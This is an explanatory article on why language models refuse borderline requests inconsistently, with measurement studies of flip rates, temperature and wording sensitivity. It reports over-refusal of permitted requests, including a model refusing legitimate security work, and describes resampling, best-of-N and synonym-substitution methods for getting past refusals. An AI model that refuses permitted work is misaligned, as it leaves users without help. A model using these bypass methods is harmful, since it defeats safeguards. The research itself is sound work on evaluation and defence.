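# Inconsistent language model decisions on borderline requests and the resampling attacks that exploit them

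## Why a refusal is a probability and not a fixed rule

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse some requests. Each developer works from a written policy on what the model should answer, answer in part or refuse. The model generates text, usually with an element of chance at every step, and a refusal is one of the texts it may generate. It does not check the request against the policy the way a spam filter checks a sender against a list of blocked addresses. The same model can therefore refuse a request once and answer it when it is sent again.

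Song lyrics are a harmless example. OpenAI's published policy, the *Model Spec* (2025), includes a user who asks for the lyrics of a song still under copyright. The approved reply declines to give the full lyrics and offers an analysis of the themes, while a reply that starts writing out the first verse counts as a violation. Suppose a teacher wants only the second verse, for a worksheet. The rule above the example is to respect creators' rights "while striving to be helpful to users", and it doesn't specify how many lines the model may quote. The teacher's request is borderline, meaning that the model's policy, or its training on that policy, does not clearly settle whether to answer. Later revisions still leave such cases to judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announces a reorganisation around five values, partly so that models can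 use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case.

### One token at a time

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the request plus everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. The software draws one token, appends it, and repeats. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write the probability of a whole reply as a product:

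$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the request and y_t is the t-th token of the reply. Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so an early draw changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Suppose that for the teacher's request, the model opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.7 and "Here" with probability 0.3. (These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over more than two openings.) The model writes the verse after "Here" and almost always refuses after "Sorry". The teacher therefore gets the verse three times in ten, and those times differ from the other seven only in the first draw.

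Temperature controls how random each draw is. A temperature of T raises the odds between any two candidate tokens to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1, the odds of 3 to 7 stay the same. At 0.5, they shrink to 9 to 49, and the verse appears about 16% of the time. At 2, they move closer to even, and the verse appears about 40% of the time. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding, so the teacher gets a refusal on every attempt.

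A model can respond differently to the same request even at temperature zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran harmful requests five times each at that setting. Llama 3.1 8B returned five identical texts for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The variation probably comes from tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips' arithmetic.

Greedy decoding hides the 0.3 probability without removing it, so a model looks more consistent than it is. Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models that refused all 100 requests in a standard harmful set under greedy decoding. For each request, they built a tree of the most likely continuations, had a second model mark the harmful ones, and added up their probabilities. The total was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, a fiftyfold difference. The tree leaves out unlikely branches, so these figures are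 lower bounds if the marking is right.

A model that refuses a request at greedy decoding can still answer it when sampled at a higher temperature. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) collected the requests that seven open models refused at greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each at a temperature of 2, well above everyday use. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of those requests received at least one coherent reply that did not refuse. The test sets also contained many harmless requests, so some of those replies were appropriate.

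### What safety training changes

The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 come from training. A model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Safety training then adjusts its weights to make refusals more likely for certain requests, without adding a list of forbidden requests.

An older experiment shows most clearly how thin the adjustment can be. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2, which opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then forced the base version, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut its share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. A base model already continues a refusal as a refusal, because refusals in ordinary text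 continue that way. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more probable. When Qi and colleagues compared the two models token by token along harmful answers, they differed mainly in the first few positions.

They attribute this to the usual training not reaching past the opening of a reply. Human demonstrators do not write answers that begin to comply and then refuse. Reward-based training scores only the model's own replies, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, the later positions get hardly any correction. So when a sampled reply does not open with a refusal, the model continues it in a way that training has changed little.

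Developers have since tried to extend the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that lowers the probability of unsafe text throughout the reply. Between the 20th and the 100th token, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as much on average as a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. This makes the model less likely to slide into a forbidden answer late in a reply, but the method still works by adjusting probabilities.

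The written policy affects these decisions only indirectly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not fully follow it. Training can lag behind revisions to the text and cannot cover every situation, and a model may generalize from its training to new cases in unintended ways.

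### Compliance rate, flips and judges

The compliance rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a given request gets a substantive answer instead of a refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines this more generally as an "elicitation probability", the probability that a reply sampled for a given query shows some specified behaviour. Here are ten attempts at each of three requests about the same song, each made in a fresh conversation. The values of p are again made up.

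| Request | p | A typical run of ten (R = refusal, A = answer) | Chance that all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full lyrics | 0.01 | R R R R R R R R R R | 90% |
| The second verse, for a worksheet | 0.3 | R A R R R R A R A R | 3% |
| A discussion of the themes | 0.99 | A A A A A A A A A A | 90% |

The middle row shows that the model's decision is a matter of probability rather than a fixed rule. With p at 0.3, a run of ten attempts contains between one and five answers about 92% of the time, and chance determines which attempts get them. The top and bottom rows alone would suggest a rule, but even in the top row, one run in ten will include an answer.

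A flip is a change of decision between attempts at the same request. Two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 2% for the full lyrics and 42% for the worksheet. The maximum is 50%, when p is one half. Larsen found flips in 18% to 28% of harmful requests, depending on the model. Decisions were least consistent on requests for copyrighted text, so the worksheet is a realistic example.

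Measuring p requires a judge, the person or model that labels each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a harmful answer. Larsen labels a reply partial if it quotes two lines of the verse and paraphrases the rest, and leaves such replies out of the compliance rate. A looser judge would get a higher p from the same replies, and the difference can be large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 replies from Llama 2 to each of 50 harmful requests, without changing the wording. A judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, while a model that also scored replies for being specific and convincing found one for half of the requests. Some replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent or off topic.

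A judge's errors matter most when p, the probability of a harmful reply, is close to zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once with greedy decoding. With 10,000 samples per query, 74.0% of the queries had at least one harmful reply. This probably means that p is tiny but not zero for most of those queries. But a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would, over 10,000 samples, flag a safe query 63% of the time, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking from many responses amplifies this kind of error. The 74% figure should not be treated as precise unless the judge wrongly flags far fewer than one harmless reply in 10,000.

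### Models that reason first

An ordinary chat model commits to complying or refusing with the first words of its reply. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, which is text it uses to work out its final answer. In the trace, it may take several paragraphs to weigh the teacher's worksheet against the songwriter's rights. Reasoning compute is the amount of computation the model uses on the trace, usually counted in tokens.

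A reasoning model writes its trace token by token, like the rest of its output, so the trace can vary between samples even when the model is trained to consult a rule. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to recall its safety policy in the trace and reason from it, which looks closer to consulting a rule. One trace for the worksheet might start with the classroom and lead to the verse, while another starts with copyright and leads to a refusal. In the extreme case, every reply drawn after a given trace agrees, and all the variation comes from which trace the model wrote. Yamaguchi and colleagues found something near this extreme for a subset of requests in all four models they tested.

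### Four kinds of inconsistency

When people complain that a model is inconsistent they may mean any of four things, and each needs its own measurement.

The table shows that the decision can vary between attempts even when the wording, settings and model stay the same. A value of p strictly between 0 and 1 is enough to cause this variation.

The value of p can vary with the wording of a request. "Type out the second verse" might have a p of 0.3 and "quote the second verse for my class" a p of 0.6, although the teacher wants the same thing. An experimenter has to sample each wording many times to detect this difference. A user who gets a refusal, rephrases and gets an answer will credit the rephrasing, but with a p of 0.3, two attempts at the original wording would have had different outcomes 42% of the time.

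The same model may also have a different p for the same request when it is allowed a longer reasoning trace. Flips almost disappear if the extra reasoning lowers p from 0.3 to 0.02, but become more common if it raises p to 0.5. You can't tell from a change in the average refusal rate which of these happened.

Refusal rates also differ between models. Larsen put the same 876 harmful requests to four small open models and had one judge label all the replies. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78.5%. This difference may be deliberate, since developers write different policies, and it alone doesn't show how consistently either model responds when the same request is repeated.

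### The user and the developer

Most people make a request only once. If the model refuses the teacher, its reply will probably read something like "Sorry, I can't provide the lyrics". That sounds like a rule, so the teacher has little reason to try again, even though a colleague who sends the same words may get the verse.

The problem is worse when the policy plainly allows the request, because every refusal is then an over-refusal. OpenAI's 2025 policy marks several over-refusals as violations, including refusing on privacy grounds to give a Toronto resident the phone number of the mayor's office. If p, the probability that the model answers, were 0.95 for that question, about one in twenty residents who asked would come away believing that the number is private.

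The developer worries instead about requests that the model usually refuses but occasionally answers. Suppose the model provides a song's full lyrics with probability p = 0.01. A tester who tries the request once has a 99% chance of seeing a refusal and may well record the request as blocked. Someone who wants the lyrics can resample, meaning ask again with the same or slightly altered wording to draw a new response, and will need 100 attempts on average. A short script can automate this, as in best-of-N attacks, which make up to N attempts and succeed if any one of them yields a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe the weakness as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

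Addressing one of these complaints can make the other worse. The teacher has to accept a single response, while the attacker samples many and keeps only the best. If a developer counters the attacker by lowering p, the probability that the model complies, for all borderline requests, the model will refuse more teachers. Unless p falls very far, the attacker will only need more attempts.

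## How often the same request gets different decisions

Larsen measured flips directly by putting each of 876 harmful requests to four open models twenty times. The study, revised in October 2026, takes 491 requests from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two standard test sets. The requests ask for harmful content outright, with no attack added. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They are small by current standards, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model received every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A seed is the starting number for the software's random draws, so a new seed amounts to a new attempt. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

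### The stability index and the flip rate

For each request, the stability index is the share of the twenty responses that carry the most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{20}$$

One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. The most common label covers 11 of the 20 responses, so the index is 0.55. The index is 1 when every response gets the same label and about a third when the responses split evenly among the three labels. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses share a label.

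The flip rate is a more sensitive measure. It is the share of requests for which the attempts did not all get the same label. Suppose a model answers a request with probability 0.05 and otherwise refuses. Two attempts will disagree less than 10% of the time, but twenty attempts will include at least one answer 64% of the time. A high flip rate can therefore come from many requests that are only slightly unpredictable.

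| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The four middle columns are based on five attempts each, so they should be lower than the last column even if temperature made no difference. Comparing these four columns with one another shows the effect of temperature. The average flip rate rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0, although Qwen 3 8B hardly changes after 0.3. The average stability index falls only from 0.977 to 0.942, because the models gave most requests the same label at every temperature.

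Most of the requests that flipped did so only occasionally. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests, depending on the model, were unstable by the 0.8 threshold. A strict model isn't necessarily consistent. Of the four models, Qwen 3 8B refused most often and had the highest flip rate, while Gemma 3 12B refused least often and had the lowest.

### Partial answers and disagreeing judges

Using three labels makes the models look less consistent than using two would. For example, one request got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. If partial answers count as compliance, the split is 2 refusals to 18 compliances and the index rises to 0.90, which is stable. If partial answers count as refusals, the split is 13 to 7 and the index is 0.65.

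When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, the flip rate averaged over the four models fell from 24.9% with three labels to 17.8%. Counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%, so for about one request in nine, a model gave a full answer on some attempts and something less on others. The 11.4% figure is more relevant for anyone worried about harmful answers.

The labels are also uncertain. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1% of them. Because most of the responses were plain refusals, two judges assigning labels at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, meaning that agreement was 62% of the way from chance to perfect. The most common disagreement, with 1,580 cases, was over responses that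 the Llama judge labelled as refusals and the Claude judge labelled as partial answers.

Counting only responses on which both judges agreed lowered the flip rate for those two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error may not explain the whole drop, because the disputed responses probably include the models' most ambiguous replies. But a good deal of inconsistency remains even when both judges agree.

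### Copyright requests and self-harm requests

Instability varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests into 12 categories by keyword. The 112 copyright requests had an average index of 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. Among the reported categories, misinformation came next at 0.822, followed by hacking at 0.862, with about a fifth of the requests unstable in each. The 15 self-harm requests averaged 0.990, and none was unstable.

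Of the 112 copyright requests, 100 (89.3%) were unstable. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had about 125 unstable requests in the entire set, according to the Llama judge's labels. Copyright therefore probably accounts for most of the instability in the study, although keywords are a crude way to sort requests and 292 requests matched no category. Larsen suggests that the models do not consistently classify reproducing copyrighted text as a harm.

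The average flip rate of 18% to 28% depends on the mix of requests. AdvBench and HarmBench test whether models refuse things they clearly should refuse, and most of their requests are blatant. The rate would probably be much higher for a set of only borderline requests, perhaps closer to the copyright figures, and it would be lower without the copyright requests.

### Why decisions flip at temperature zero

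Five attempts at temperature zero ought to produce five identical replies, but in Larsen's data 5% to 12% of requests flipped anyway.

The inconsistency starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model does a vast number of such sums to compute the probability of each token.

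The reply to a request can depend on how many other people are using the server. A shared server processes several requests together, and the number it processes at once, known as the batch size, changes. The software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the whole chip busy. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that another common explanation is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, graphics chips run many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, but a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time.

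Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The team then rewrote the operations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time to generate 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42. Developers of serving software have since adopted it, beginning with SGLang, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

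Computing with more digits of precision also makes replies more consistent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy replies to mathematics problems across different hardware and batch settings. Over 90% of the replies diverged at some point with 16-bit numbers in the BF16 format, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a rounding difference changes the chosen token only if the two likeliest tokens are almost tied. Most divergences therefore change the wording but not the decision. For the teacher's request for a second verse, the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.7 and "Here" with probability 0.3, which is too far from a tie for rounding to turn the refusal into an answer. At temperature zero, the decision flips only on the few requests where the model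 is almost undecided, or where a small change later in the reply turns a full answer into a partial one.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that across repeated runs at temperature zero, only 12% to 58% of responses matched exactly, but the refusal verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes in one direction almost cancelled those in the other, so the overall results barely changed.

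Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, isolated the effect of batching by running the same prompts alone and in batches of up to 32. In three very small models, automatic scoring found a change in 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were refusals in different words, which the scoring software had misread. The corrected rate is about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes from answer to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. When Kadadekar reran 55 tests whose label had changed before, 22 changed again with ordinary software and none changed with software that adds in the same order at every batch size.

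These rates are well below Larsen's 5% to 12%, partly because the measures differ. Larsen uses three labels and counts a request if any one of five attempts differs. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also caused some of the flips, because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and could label the same text differently each time. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of those sets, so the judge alone caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 such sets.

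### A hundred attempts at 90 requests

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used fewer requests and repeated them more often. The method is adapted from reliability engineering, where testers expose electronic parts to heat or vibration so that faults appear sooner. Broadwater stressed the model by raising its temperature setting and repeating each request many times.

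Broadwater first measured the failure rate of one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, which was about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A second phase compared GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. To imitate an ordinary benchmark, Broadwater collected three replies to each prompt at temperature zero and scored each reply 0, 0.5 or 1. Broadwater then tested the models more deeply by collecting 100 replies per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

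"Failure" covers more here than harmful answers. It includes incoherent text, and also any reply to a harmful request that doesn't explicitly refuse, even if the reply is harmless. The two models that Broadwater examines most closely fail in quite different ways:

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, three replies per prompt | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful replies, out of 100 per prompt | 1.3% | 5.4% |
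| Replies without an explicit refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Incoherent replies | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Broadwater concludes that the models look alike in a shallow test, with three replies per prompt, but differ by a factor of 2.5 in a deep one, with 100. Counting only harmful replies raises that factor to 4.2. An average over three replies per prompt is noisier than an average over 100, but the two should be roughly equal. Yet applying the benchmark's scoring to Gemma's results in the deep test gives 0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141, or about 0.88, far below the 0.978 from the shallow test. With some 270 replies, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that size. Something besides the number of replies probably differed between the two tests, such as how the judge applied its instructions.

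Repeating prompts helps find those that fail only some of the time. For all four models, the share of prompts that never failed was lower in the test that repeated each prompt more times. This has to happen if some failures are rare, and the scoring problem casts less doubt on it than on the rest of the result.

Temperature had little effect on the average failure rate of three of the models, and GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. Larsen found more flips at higher temperatures, but the two results are compatible. If one prompt goes from never failing to failing half the time, and another goes from always failing to failing half the time, both prompts now flip but the average failure rate stays the same.

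### How many attempts a refusal test needs

Larsen tested how well a small sample predicts the most common label among all twenty responses from Llama 3.1 8B. A single response, drawn from any of the temperatures, matched that label 92.5% of the time. Three responses raised the figure to 95.1%, and ten raised it to 97.8%.

When the temperature was fixed, a single response matched the most common label among five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at 1.0. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the single response is one of the five. Larsen recommends one attempt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, at least five at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

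They also measure only what a model usually does, so a harmful request that the model answers one time in ten still counts as refused.

Estimating the compliance rate p takes more attempts. The standard error of an estimate from n independent attempts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the teacher's request, where p is 0.3, twenty attempts will usually give an estimate between 0.1 and 0.5, and a hundred will usually give one between about 0.2 and 0.4. Broadwater found that estimates changed little after 20 to 50 attempts per prompt, but those were averages over many prompts, which settle sooner than the estimate for any single prompt. Broadwater estimates that 50 attempts at each prompt in a hypothetical set of 225 would cost only $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three attempts at each.

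Ruling out rare answers is the most demanding task. If every one of n attempts gets a refusal, the largest p that remains plausible is the one for which such a run would happen just 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n$$

After three refusals in a row, the probability p that the model answers a request could still be as high as 0.63. After 20 refusals the limit is 0.14, and after 100 it is 0.03. To show that p is below 0.01 for a single request, a developer needs about 300 refusals in a row. Nguyen and colleagues read the replies from their test of Llama 2 and estimated that 42% of the 50 requests got at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts, although the success rate on a single attempt was low. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used.

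### Frontier models in 2026

The largest model Larsen tested has 12 billion parameters, and the strongest Broadwater tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. There is less evidence on more recent commercial models, but some of them clearly flip too. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes an experiment that asked models to rate a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetic variation. GPT-5.1 Chat declined to give a rating in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 in a later repeat. Even at temperature zero, it refused on some runs and answered on others. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, gave a rating in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website but never through the developer API. Because the experiment used only one request, it shows that flips happen in such models but not how common they are.

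Anyone counting refusals from a commercial service also has to exclude technical faults. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported a "42% stochastic refusal rate" for Claude. The final version withdraws the figure because the supposed refusals were server overload errors.

Overall refusal rates seem to be reproducible. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared two rounds of responses from 13 models to the same 138 queries. The correlation between the rounds was 0.975, and refusal rates differed by about 3 percentage points on average. But a model's overall rate can stay the same while its individual decisions change, if as many requests switch from refused to answered as from answered to refused.

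*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing truly borderline requests. The team wrote 141 research prompts about protein design, in three tiers of biological risk, and gave each prompt to 19 models, five times per model, at a temperature of 0.7. The borderline tier concerns proteins from dangerous pathogens such as the tuberculosis bacterium. In that tier, GPT-5.5 refused 51.9% of the time, Grok 4.20 54.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 91.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 0.4%. A rate near 50% can mean that the model refuses each prompt about half the time, or that it always refuses half of the prompts and always answers the rest.

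Two of the Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, seem to make the same decision almost every time they get the same prompt. They disagreed with each other in only 6 of 703 matched trials, even though each refused about a third of the harmless prompts. If either model had decided at random on more than a few prompts, they would have disagreed much more often. Six disagreements suggest that two attempts at the same prompt would get different decisions no more than about 2% of the time.

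The consistency may come from a filter around the models rather than the models themselves, since a filter could return the same decision for a given prompt every time. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals gave the same kind of reason, an appeal to safety policy. On a separate set of 15 plainly dangerous requests, all of those models' refusals came back as blocked responses. Claude Fable 5.1 may have a similar filter for cybersecurity requests. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), the model's refusals in that category contained no text and seemed to depend only on the prompt.

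In early 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model without the additional safeguards that Anthropic's public models have, so that they could search their own software for security flaws. Cloudflare ran it on more than fifty of its own code repositories and described the results in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model sometimes refused legitimate security work, and "even the same request can produce different outcomes across runs". It once refused to examine a project and later agreed, after a change to the project's environment that had nothing to do with the code. Cloudflare gives no counts, so its results can't be compared with Larsen's percentages. It concluded that the model's own refusals were too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary, and that any public release of such a model would need further safeguards.

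## How small changes of wording move the decision

Suppose the model refuses a teacher who writes "Type out the second verse", and the teacher tries again with "Write out the second verse". The two requests mean the same thing, so the model is inconsistent if it answers the second far more often than the first. If the teacher instead adds "for a worksheet in my English class", a different answer may be correct, because a policy could reasonably treat classroom use differently.

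Removing words can also change a request. Someone who asks how to do something "without getting caught" has stated a bad intent, and a developer may want the model to refuse that request but answer the same request without the phrase. OpenAI has tested attacks that rewrite requests to remove such statements of intent. Many best-of-N attacks instead change individual letters at random, which leaves the meaning of the request unchanged.

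A small edit can change a model's decision without the model being inconsistent, because the edit may change a detail that the model's rule depends on. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful political activity, such as a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government between versions. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the versions set in China and 24% of those set in other countries. Consistently applying a rule against helping with Chinese politics would produce that gap, whether or not the rule is a good one.

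Researchers sometimes change a request by accident. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested how models respond when a user disputes their answer, using five phrasings meant to be equivalent. The models abandoned their answer 0.9% of the time under one phrasing and 25% to 30% of the time under three others, which left out an explicit request to reconsider. At least half of the apparent retreats were objections to the wording, such as a model's reply that it had no friends when the user claimed they disagreed.

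A fair test of wording must change the wording without changing what is requested. It must also separate the effect of wording from chance, either by sampling each wording several times or by setting the temperature to zero, where few decisions vary between runs.

### Replacing a single word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, come closest to meeting both conditions. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Their requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, and they kept only those that a model refused. In each request they replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. As a control, they replaced an inert word, one with almost no influence on refusal. Each model answered every version ten times.

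The synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points, which could be chance. The 28-point drop came from Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which the team developed its method, so it may somewhat overstate the effect. But the rate still fell by about 22 points on the Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

A synonym rarely means exactly the same as the original word, so the team had two other models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, check whether each edited request still asked for the same thing. Luna accepted 61% of the edits and Haiku 79%. On the edits that both accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. That range is a better estimate of real inconsistency than 3 to 28 points, although no human checked the edits.

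For 57 requests, the method picked out a phrase such as "what steps" or "without getting caught" instead of a single word. Deleting the phrase lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points. The two checking models accepted only about a tenth of the shortened versions as the same request, and Zhang and colleagues count the deletions as changed requests. The largest effect in the experiment is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency. A request that includes "without getting caught" also isn't obviously harmless, whatever label the benchmark gives it.

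The same kind of replacement also works on harmful requests, but less reliably. It lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 10 points counting only the edits that both checking models accepted. The share of replies that a safety model rated as harmful rose by 4 points at most, so many of the replies that no longer refused still gave nothing dangerous. For a quarter of the harmful requests, no synonym was free of associations with harm.

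### How the refusal direction finds the word

Zhang and colleagues chose which word to replace by taking a measurement inside the model. As a model processes a request, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The hidden state just before the reply begins strongly influences whether the model refuses. A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction in that space is one way of moving the point.

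The team took 96 requests and 24 pairs of words. Each pair matched a word associated with harm to a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each request and recorded the hidden state h just before the reply. For request r and word pair w, the difference is

$$D_{r,w} = h^{\text{harm}}_{r,w} - h^{\text{neutral}}_{r,w}$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the effect of a stray word at the end. The direction, μ, is the average of these differences over all requests and word pairs. Different harm words mostly moved the hidden state the same way. With requests and words not used to compute μ, the harm word still moved the state along μ in 95% of cases.

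To find the word to replace, the team deleted each word of a request in turn, ran the model on the shortened text, and measured how far the hidden state moved back along μ. They then replaced the word whose deletion moved it the furthest.

The team also changed the hidden state directly, leaving the text alone, to test whether μ affects refusal or is only correlated with it. Subtracting 1.5 times μ from requests with a stray harm word at the end lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 28 points. Adding the same amount to the original requests raised it by 4 to 39 points. Random vectors of the same length changed the rate by at most 2 points.

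The team used the direction to score 71,583 words on Qwen3.5-4B and built a similar ranking for each of the other models. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. The rankings agreed only moderately between models (the correlations with Qwen3.5-4B's ranking ran from 0.36 to 0.76), so one model may refuse a wording that another answers. The associations between words and refusal probably come from training. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy language models, reports that Xue and colleagues traced over-refusal to harmless phrases in the training data that models had learned to associate with refusing.

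### Asking for a doctor in nine ways

People asking ordinary questions run into the same problem, even when they aren't trying to get around anything. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, and restaurants in far fewer places. They asked each of nine phrasings three times per city, giving 300 replies per phrasing for every service except restaurants.

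The model never refused to list a few well-regarded options by name, for any service. When asked which doctor or nursing home it would trust most, or which it would pick for a family member, it refused 64% to 84% of the time. It never refused to recommend a restaurant. A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rarely refused any of the questions it received.

Someone looking for a nursing home for a parent might use any of these phrasings and want the same reply, but the requests differ slightly. "Well-regarded" refers to reputation, while "trust most" calls for a personal judgment, and a policy could allow the first and discourage the second.

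Ibrahim and Zaki made a cleaner comparison while preparing the study. They needed the names of individual doctors, but the model often gave the names of clinics. When they demanded individual doctors only, refusals rose from 22 to between 61 and 68 out of 108 replies. They then tried requesting the same names as a numbered list with each doctor's full name and practice. This wording did not cause the extra refusals, and the share of replies that named a doctor rose from 45% to 63%.

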